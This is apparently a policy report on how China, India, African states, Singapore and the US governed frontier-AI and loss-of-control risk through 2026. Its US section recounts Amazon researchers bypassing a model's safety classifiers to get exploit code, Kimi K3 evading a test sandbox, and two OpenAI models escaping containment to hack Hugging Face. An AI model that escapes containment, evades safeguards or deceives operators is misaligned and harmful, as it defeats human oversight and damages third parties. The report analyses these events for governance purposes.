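| Agents that act improperly | Joint guidelines, May 2026 | Guidance |
| Weapons knowledge and loss of control | Safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | Guidance |

Under the 2023 rules, companies must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing material that incites subversion or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* describes as censorship the pressure on companies to avoid some of these categories of content, and Sheehan and Singer conclude that control of politically sensitive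 content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules.

The rules exempt models that developers do not offer to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore use a powerful model internally to build a better one without having to follow the rules, much as it can under the EU's AI Act.

Later binding rules have mostly focused on the same concern, AI's effects on its users. The regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI, but AI Safety in China found that the revision created no new duties for developers.

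China's AI guidance comes closest to practical control where it deals with agents. Under the regulator's May 2026 guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The term could mean something as ordinary as an agent deleting the wrong files, though the same safeguards would help with worse failures.

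China's AI safety guidance can become binding law. Four months after the first framework, TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed to implement it, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such documents into binding rules much faster than the United States does. Standards in effect by October 2025 included those for labelling AI-generated content, which also serve the Party's interest in controlling information. Several groups of legal scholars have drafted a general AI law, and in August 2026 a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research on legislation. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a government that had grown more cautious since 2023 and preferred updating the framework each year to passing new law.

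### A network in place of a testing institute

China's counterpart to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. It links existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its name reflects both of the Party's aims, development and security.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits a group of internationally connected experts, whom it calls policy entrepreneurs (Kingdon's term), with designing a body that could discuss frontier risks with foreigners and still suit Chinese politics. The one-sentence extinction warning of May 2023 and the Bletchley summit had made AI safety a legitimate subject for policy, though still secondary to growth. Some of the experts appear genuinely worried about catastrophe.

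The association has mainly represented China abroad. Its members have their own researchers and computing power, and some test models. The government has not published a budget for the association, so its resources are hard to compare with Britain's £100 million. Nor has the government given it a known mandate to examine models before release. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Chinese testing for frontier risks lagged behind American testing, even though the second framework called for a national system of safety assessment.

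### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the catalogue bans the export of some technologies outright and restricts the export of a longer list. The draft would ban the export of models trained on the most sensitive national data, high-performing agents built for defence or core government work, and AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code.

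Advanced models in general would go on the restricted list. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives three tests, any one of which is enough:

- training that took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- a place among the world's ten most capable models.

The first figure is the same as the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Biden required developers above it to report their safety tests, while the Chinese ministries would control the transfer of the technology to foreigners. A Chinese company could exceed the threshold without running any test for loss of control.

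The controls would have large exemptions. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology already published as open source or in academic papers would not be covered. By Rong's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but their open versions would be exempt, while Baidu's closed model, ERNIE 5.0, would be covered. The ministries would control sales of ownership, licences for foreign use, foreign takeovers and the installation abroad of restricted models that are not public.

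The attempted sale of Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, helps explain that choice. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2–2.5 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. The draft would set out in advance which technologies the state wants to keep.

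Officials gave misuse as a reason, and a ban on exporting tools for malicious code fits that reason. But preventing misuse doesn't explain why a foreign company would need permission to buy a powerful closed model when anyone abroad can download an equally powerful open one and try to strip out its safeguards. Rivalry with the United States over who owns the technology explains this better, together with the value to Chinese companies of winning users abroad through cheap and open models. In July, Reuters reported that the authorities had talked with large technology companies about possibly restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Such restrictions would have meant a harder choice between openness and security.

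The commerce ministry also spoke of preventing "the risk of losing control over technologies", in the wording of Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Here the phrase means China losing control of valuable technology by letting it spread, not humanity losing control of an AI system. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register the listed transfers since the day the draft came out.

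### Do Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously?

China's leaders may sincerely worry about losing control of AI. The frameworks appear to be written for Chinese readers. Sheehan and Singer note that the regulator launched the second one at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly, where Chinese diplomats instead promoted the use of AI in other countries' economies. The warnings have also become more technical every year, which would hardly be necessary if the government only wanted praise. The Party also has a selfish reason to worry, because an AI system beyond human control would threaten its own hold on power, and it might find this danger easier to imagine than most governments do because it tolerates no rival centre of power.

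The other reading is that talk of safety serves diplomacy and control at home. A government can praise human control at a conference without committing to much. Calling for global rules also wins China a part in writing them, and *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) describes a government that wants an equal say. A China analyst told Axios, in *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), that Beijing had used talks with the Biden administration mainly to gather information and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated research institute accepted that loss of control was possible but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely to happen soon.

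Some commonly cited evidence proves little about whether the Chinese government is worried about AI. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). A cynical government would have rejected the proposal, but so would a worried one that suspected the United States of trying to preserve its lead. Censorship of chatbots is also weak evidence, because the Party would censor them whether or not it feared them.

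Better evidence would come from a measure that reduces the risk and requires the Party to give up something it wants. For example, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* suggests binding rules at least as strong as SB 53, a 2025 California law that makes large frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Another such measure would be for a regulator to delay a leading Chinese model, or keep its weights private, because it had failed a test for loss of control. Regulators had an opportunity to do this in August 2026, when Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at the British institute. A less demanding test is whether China sends technical experts to the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to the following month.

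Judging by the record so far, Chinese officials appear to consider loss of control real enough to plan for but too distant to justify slowing the country's own companies. That position is coherent, and saying that officials take the risk "seriously" overstates it only if the word means being willing to give up growth.

### China on the four steps

| Step | Score by December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
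| Official statements | Strong | Xi called for permanent human control, and official frameworks describe AI seeking power. |
| Dedicated institutions | Partial | The association covers frontier risk but has no known power to examine models before release. |
| Money | Unclear | The government publishes no budget for work on loss of control. |
| Binding duties | None specific to the risk | Developers must control content and register services, but need not test for loss of control. |

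The last score is stronger evidence of priorities than the same score is in Britain or the United States, because Xi faces no independent legislature and the regulator took only about four months to bring the generative AI rules from first draft into force. If the leadership wanted developers to test for loss of control, it could probably require them to within a year. The leadership's best defence is that the science of testing is still immature, which Sheehan and Singer say is true everywhere. Sunak made much the same argument in 2023. But Chinese regulators made companies test chatbots for political content without waiting for the science to mature.

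## India and African states put development first, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, AI policy in India and the African states has mostly been about growth, public services and access to computing power, and has hardly addressed existential risk. These countries have no frontier developer of their own. The United States, China and Britain can summon the people who build frontier models, and the European Union can fine them, but most governments can do neither.

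### Why governments without frontier developers look elsewhere

The obvious reason India and African states put development first is that they have little influence over AI. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. In an interview for *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that so few countries make frontier systems that nobody needs to wait for the rest of the world to agree.

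A leader's influence over AI developers can matter more than how much the leader cares about extinction risk. If a measure lowers the chance of human extinction by Δp, a country of N people can expect it to save N × Δp of its own citizens. India has about four times as many people as the United States, so the same Δp is worth about four times as much to a leader who counts only compatriots. But an American president can pressure OpenAI and Anthropic directly, so an Indian prime minister can achieve only a much smaller Δp. The prime minister still has some influence through India's market, which Nolan reports is Anthropic's second-largest. The EU already uses access to its own market to regulate foreign developers.

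Governments short of teachers, clinics and power stations also have more urgent uses for their money and officials. Many of them fear that high costs, regulation or products that don't fit their needs will shut them out of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) says this fear helped turn international attention from safety to adoption. Governments with this fear may suspect that rich countries are using limits on frontier models to keep their lead. That suspicion became more reasonable in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to its two strongest models.

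### What African AI strategies contain

The best evidence on African governments comes from Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, who compared official texts from across the continent in July. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, keeping only those in which AI was a central subject. They also read the published AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union. (Their introduction counts twelve countries, but their methods and results cover thirteen.)

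Iluobe and Selvan considered sorting the texts by computer, but the collection was too small and too mixed. They read each document in full instead and coded the strategies on four dimensions:

- **Tone:** enthusiastic, cautious, or "instrumental", which means treating AI as a development tool that needs managing.
- **Development emphasis:** how far the government presents AI as a driver of the economy and public services.
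- **Safety:** how prominent ethics, governance and risk management are.
- **Framework depth:** whether the strategy sets out institutions, monitoring and enforcement or only hopes.

The study sorted the speeches and statements into three groups. "Development Champions" talk mainly about growth, "Governance Advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" combine large ambitions with some discussion of risk.

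They also distinguished "proximate" from "structural" safety. Proximate safety covers harm from existing systems, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime. Structural safety covers AI-enabled concentration of power, weaker democratic oversight and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Existential risk is only one part of structural safety.

All thirteen countries scored high on development. On safety, two scored high, four medium-high, one medium and six low. The risks in these documents were overwhelmingly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, so a high safety score does not mean that a government worries about loss of control. Iluobe and Selvan found structural risks largely absent. Their conclusion that such risks seem to get no attention at all overstates their evidence, since Kenya's strategy discusses the power of technology platforms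 and foreign control of data.

Nigeria's government ties AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy. Its strategy also includes a formal framework for assessing risks, which earned it a high safety score. Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub, and its strategy scored medium-high. Ethiopia is one of the poorer countries in the sample, and its strategy also scored medium-high. But Ethiopian leaders' speeches scored low, and in 2026 Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed summed up his view as "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI".

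Ethiopia is the extreme case of a wider pattern. Iluobe and Selvan scored both a strategy and speeches for nine countries. The speeches scored lower on safety than the strategy in four countries, the same in four and higher only in South Africa. The officials who draft strategies seem to give risk slightly more attention than the politicians who promote them, though a leader opening a technology fair would probably leave out the risks whatever their priorities.

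Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that scores like these are a weak guide to what governments do. Governments may lack the staff or money to carry out their strategies, so Nigeria, for example, could have an excellent risk framework that nobody uses. Scores can also understate a government's work, because security services and regulators may do work that no published strategy mentions. Iluobe and Selvan left out some statements because they lacked translations, and they do not report whether a second reader would have given the same scores. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample covers the governments most engaged with the subject.

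### India's AI Impact Summit

Narendra Modi's government hosted the fourth global AI summit, the first in a developing country, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. The summit admitted some 300,000 people, unlike the small closed meeting the British had held at Bletchley. Its slogan was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The organisers chose seven themes, called chakras: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth.

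Catastrophic risk did come up in New Delhi. Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature" and wrote that for India and the Global South, safety was closely tied to inclusion. Sam Altman of OpenAI told delegates that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. But Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Nolan that risks such as loss of control "were discussed in the corridors" and never reached the official outcome.

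The final declaration supports Brakel's claim. The text reproduced in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. The closest thing to a warning is a statement that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important.

The New Delhi Declaration asked for little and attracted many signatures. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements on 21 February. The embassy's list has 89 (87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for rural development), and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91. China and Russia signed, as did the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. Rwanda, Kenya and Ethiopia are on the embassy's list, but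 Nigeria and South Africa are not. The United States signed even though the White House's Michael Kratsios told the same summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", which indicates how little the declaration required.

India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, so they evidently did not object to such language when another host proposed it. India left that language out when it was the host.

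The companies' pledges weakened in the same way. At the Seoul summit in 2024, developers had promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not develop or release a model that exceeded them. In New Delhi, they promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, published by the US research institute IAPS, calls this a retreat, but adds that several companies had still not published the safety plans they promised in Seoul.

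The summit succeeded mainly in attracting investment. Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology within two years, and the conglomerate Reliance and its telecoms arm alone pledged $110 billion over seven years. India's spending on safety is tiny by comparison. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion) for a national AI programme and set aside roughly ₹20 crore of it, or 0.2 percent, for all work on "safe and trusted" AI. *Astra* (2026), a white paper that sorts AI dangers in India's digital public services into 37 classes, leaves out existential and catastrophic risks as speculative under present conditions.

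Some critics doubted that development was the real priority. The Wire's *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ promises little more than spectacle* (2026) analysed 793 public events at the summit and concluded that the government and large technology companies had set the agenda. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* described the summit as a continuation of Paris, with governments showing off national champions. A summit can attract data centres without doing much for the poor, so "development first" better describes how Modi's government presented its priorities than what the summit achieved.

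### Why Singapore is different

Singapore has about 6 million people and no frontier developer, yet its government has made AI safety a focus of its diplomacy. Two public bodies committed S$50 million over five years to research on digital trust, including safety, according to The Edge Singapore. The centre they funded became the country's AI safety institute in 2024. In April 2025 the government convened researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions. They drew up the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of research priorities on assessing AI risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release. A follow-up meeting was due in Singapore, IAPS reports.

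Prime Minister Lawrence Wong signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier models. On 28 October he proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). He based it on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Participating countries would agree on categories of incident, exchange reports securely and find out what works before building anything larger. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. Users also see serious failures, he said, but existing rules don't require anyone to report many of them.

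Wealth explains part of the difference, since one of the world's richest countries can more easily afford safety research. But it predicts little within Africa. Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire are richer per head than Rwanda and Ethiopia, yet their strategies scored lower on safety. Kenya, the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, is far from the continent's richest country. State capacity doesn't explain India's choices either, since its government runs digital identity and payment systems for more than a billion people and could staff a serious testing institute if it wanted one.

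Strategic position is a better explanation. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has pointed to limits on the country's energy, water and data-centre capacity (Malay Mail, 2026). These limits mean Singapore can't offer investors India's scale, but it can offer a place that both Americans and Chinese trust. In *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026), Teo presents safety as giving people the confidence to use AI, which is also good for business in a trading hub. India can offer a vast market and workforce, and it wants to speak for the Global South, where access to AI is a more popular cause than safety. With only a few cases, this explanation is plausible but unproven, and wealth probably determines how far a government can follow its strategy.

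Singapore's record has limits too. In October 2026, Teo called AI companies' safeguards insufficient (CNA, *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*, 2026). Four days later, her government was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026).

| Step | India | African states studied | Singapore |
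|---|---|---|---|
| Official statements | Weak. Its own summit declaration omits the risk. | Mostly absent, though Kenya and South Africa signed the September call. | Moderate. The prime minister backed human control and incident reporting. |
| Dedicated institutions | Weak. Its safety institute works mainly on nearer-term problems. | Weak. Only Kenya belongs to the network of institutes. | Moderate. It has a safety institute and convenes researchers. |
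| Money | Very little. All AI safety work got 0.2 percent of the national programme. | Unknown | Modest. S$50 million covers digital trust as a whole. |
| Binding duties | None specific to the risk | None known | None specific to the risk |

### Is it reasonable to put development first?

The case for these priorities is strong. A clinic will almost certainly save lives this year, while a poor country's spending on AI control might change nothing. Iluobe and Selvan say governments with these priorities treat safety as a "luxury good", something to buy once they have met basic needs. They quote Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian banker and philanthropist, who applies this reasoning to AI in general and thinks Africa shouldn't discuss it while people lack electricity.

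Iluobe and Selvan reply that the dangers are already present. Altered audio clips helped inflame ethnic tension around Kenya's 2022 election, and OpenAI reported attempts to use its tools to influence a presidential election in Ghana. They add that technology companies influence what governments regard as urgent, and so help create the supposed choice between safety and growth. The election examples are good reasons to regulate deepfakes, but weak evidence that Ethiopia should worry about human extinction from AI.

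A better reply to governments that put development first is that a global catastrophe would also harm countries that had no part in causing it. An engineered pandemic would cross borders and do the most damage where hospitals are scarce. An AI system that nobody could shut down would threaten people in Lagos as much as in San Francisco. Iluobe and Selvan also warn that a few governments are writing the rules for advanced AI now, and that countries that join later will find those rules hard to change.

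Mauritania has little reason to pay for research on controlling superintelligence, because its money would barely alter the risk. Supporting limits on other countries' developers would cost much less. The first signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) include the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, two of the three countries that Iluobe and Selvan classed as Governance Advocates. None of the other eight countries whose speeches they studied was on that list, and neither was India, though the call remained open for signature. Poverty and lack of influence can justify a small budget, but they are a weak reason not to sign. A government might still decline to avoid offending the US government or delaying its own access to the technology.

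Barbados tried to address the worry about access when it hosted a summit on AI safety with the United Nations on 23 November 2026. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Together, these proposals form a fairly clear bargain in which developing countries would support limits on frontier models in return for a share of the technology.

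## A security threat brings model review to Washington, April to August 2026

The US government can impose limits on the companies that build most frontier models, while small countries such as Barbados can only ask for such limits. In June 2026, the US government made one company withdraw two models. Donald Trump had spent the previous year removing AI rules and promising developers fewer obstacles, but his officials changed course after a model turned out to be extremely good at hacking.

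### The model Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

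Anthropic gave the model to eleven large partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers could use them.

Security officials had good reason to care about a model that could find "zero-days", which are software flaws that the developers don't know about and so have had no time to fix. Few people can find these flaws, which limits how many hospitals, banks and power grids attackers can break into. A model that finds them cheaply removes that limit. It helps defenders too, but they have to repair every copy of the software, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. Anthropic also warned that other developers would soon have models with the same skill, and that some of those developers might be less careful.

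Officials could therefore try to keep hostile states away from the model and fix software before rivals built similar models. Security agencies already did both kinds of work. Anthropic was talking to US officials about Mythos, and it described the model's abilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", which was already Trump's main aim for AI.

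### An order pulled in May and signed in June

By spring some of Trump's advisers were discussing mandatory review. Kevin Hassett, the director of his National Economic Council, suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to an essay in Just Security. In late May Trump was due to sign an order on AI security, but he withdrew it hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American firms competing with China. On 2 June he signed an order that *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes as nearly identical.

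Much of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with protecting government computers. Under its section on frontier models, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to set up a review process. They were to write a classified test of hacking ability, and the NSA's director would use it to decide which models were powerful enough to be "covered frontier models".

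Developers could then choose to ask whether a model under development was covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help officials choose those partners. Trump cited only his general authority as president, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. Biden's order had required developers to report on their models, while Trump's invited them to provide the models themselves, with no penalty for refusing.

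| Date in 2026 | Action | Office responsible | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Voluntary early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The president's general authority |
| 12 June | Licence required for foreign access to two Anthropic models | Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and export regulations |
| 25 June (reported) | Request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices, for cyber and for science policy | None cited |
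| 26 and 30 June | Partial, then full, removal of the licence requirement | Commerce Department | The same export-control powers |
| Early August | Unpublished framework for reviewing models | The bodies named in the June order | The June order |

### The export-control letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored it and blocked dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

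Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model. The rule also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

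Lutnick relied on two powers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The first lets his department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service. Lutnick named China and Russia as the danger, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

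The legal argument was weak in places. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. The lawyers at Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using rules about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to restrict all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued, and in a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress demanded the factual basis for the decision. In July, according to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and did not have to.

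The public evidence of danger was also thin. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including one of its own small, older models, could reproduce the exploit from Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but government testers also examined Fable's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

Some observers suspected a different motive, hostility to Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February, during a dispute over limits on military use of its models. A commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* treats the letter as one more way to hurt a company the administration disliked. That may explain why Anthropic got an order without warning, but not why officials restrained OpenAI's next model two weeks later.

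On 26 June Lutnick let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to DW. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if the company broke its promises.

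### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios's source said that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that such intervention was now normal for models of that strength.

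OpenAI agreed, but said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The limited release to partners began on 26 June. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

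### Voluntary review or licensing?

In October the policy analyst Adam Conner described the result as licensing in all but name in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner (2026) also asks which models the review framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. He had made the main argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that together the steps let officials set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and influence when everyone else does. The order calls participation voluntary, but developers have all seen what happened to Anthropic.

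Conner's view also had support on the right. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had concluded in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order was really setting up mandatory approval.

The administration rejects this description. When Axios reported in July that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House had also posted that it does not oversee AI models, because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to the law firm King & Spalding. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, presents the order as a standard version of what the industry was already doing. This is partly true, since Anthropic had restricted Mythos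 Preview two months before Trump signed the order.

Lutnick himself undercut the official account that companies need no approval. In a 30 June post quoted by GovConWire, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

Developers can still legally release a model without asking the government, so "licensing" overstates the officials' legal power. But a developer with a model as capable as Mythos must now expect that officials may delay it or have it withdrawn, without the published standard, deadline and right of appeal that an ordinary licensing system would have. Anthropic said in June that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

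Officials finished the framework in early August and presented it to the leading companies at the White House, but they do not plan to publish it. The public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, according to a second report by Fortune (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and places no restriction on open models after their release. That is a large gap in a policy meant to keep hacking tools from foreign adversaries, because anyone can download an open Chinese model. In Anthropic's tests, China's Kimi K2.7 could already do everything in the Amazon report.

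### Who wanted review and who feared delay

Trump's officials disagreed about how far review should go. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pushed privately for some oversight, while David Sacks, an outside adviser on AI, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worried that it would slow development or favour the largest companies. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described these camps in October, after Trump had told a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to settle AI policy.

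Offices also competed for control. The Commerce Department has the legal powers, since it runs both export controls and CAISI. OSTP, under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on technology but has no comparable authority, and one source dismissed its staff as "thinkers". *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the rivalry was visible at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Kratsios led the first day and Lutnick the second, each with his own list of famous executives. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news".

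Officials' positions on review did not follow the rivalry between their offices. In 2025 Lutnick had complained that officials used national security as a cover for regulation, but a year later he used national security to take two products off the market. Kratsios's office helped ask OpenAI for a delay, yet in Chapel Hill he credited American success to "flexible policy frameworks". The US delegation pressed other countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI while the administration was still debating one at home, modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Sacks told the ministers that he opposed the idea.

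Both sides agreed that the United States must stay ahead of China. Supporters of review could argue that Chinese intelligence might obtain a powerful hacking model, and sceptics could answer that delay would let Chinese developers catch up. Trump accepted the sceptics' argument when he withdrew the May draft, but he signed nearly the same text within days. His aims had not changed, so the policy probably shifted because of new evidence about hacking, though only as far as those aims allowed.

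### What a test of hacking can miss

Hacking and foreign access fit this policy easily. The June order does not mention loss of control. It also omits biological weapons, although Trump's 2025 action plan had recommended testing for them. Biden's order had listed evading human control among the abilities that made a model dangerous. Trump's order would not cover a model that deceived its operators but was poor at hacking.

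Anthropic's and Axios's accounts of the two reviews do not mention tests for loss of control either. In Fable's case, CAISI examined whether a malicious user could get around the safeguards, which is a different question from whether a model would resist correction or act against its operators unprompted. The order requires only a measure of "advanced cyber capabilities", though the classified test may include more.

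A hacking test is still relevant to loss of control, because a model needs hacking skills to break out of a restricted computer system, copy itself or hide its tracks. A high score therefore means that a failure of control would be more dangerous. But the test measures ability, so it gives little evidence of how the model is inclined to act.

An accident in July illustrated the difference. Two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models between 9 and 13 July, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the escape in late July, about a week before the White House presented its framework.

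Export controls could not have prevented this, because no foreign spy or criminal was using the models. A 30-day review before release might not have prevented it either. The models did the damage while they were still being tested, and a review that begins just before trusted partners receive a model can come too late. To prevent such accidents, officials would have to inspect how developers contain models inside their laboratories.

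### Does a security policy widen or narrow?

People who worry about loss of control can reasonably argue for starting with hacking. The Trump administration acted on security concerns within two months of the Mythos announcement, whereas it had cancelled Biden's order despite warnings about extinction. The June order also created a process that officials could use for other dangers. The Just Security essay that quotes Hassett calls it "scaffolding" for compulsory review, because the government will have a test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Officials could add a test for deception or self-copying. Anthropic has promised them earlier access, dedicated staff and computing power, which would help with such tests.

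Officials have also learned that they can delay a frontier model, which Biden's reporting rule did not let them do. Security scares can also bring in other institutions, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in response to both the Anthropic shutdown and the OpenAI escape, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Their letter raised a problem of foreign access and a failure of control with the same officials.

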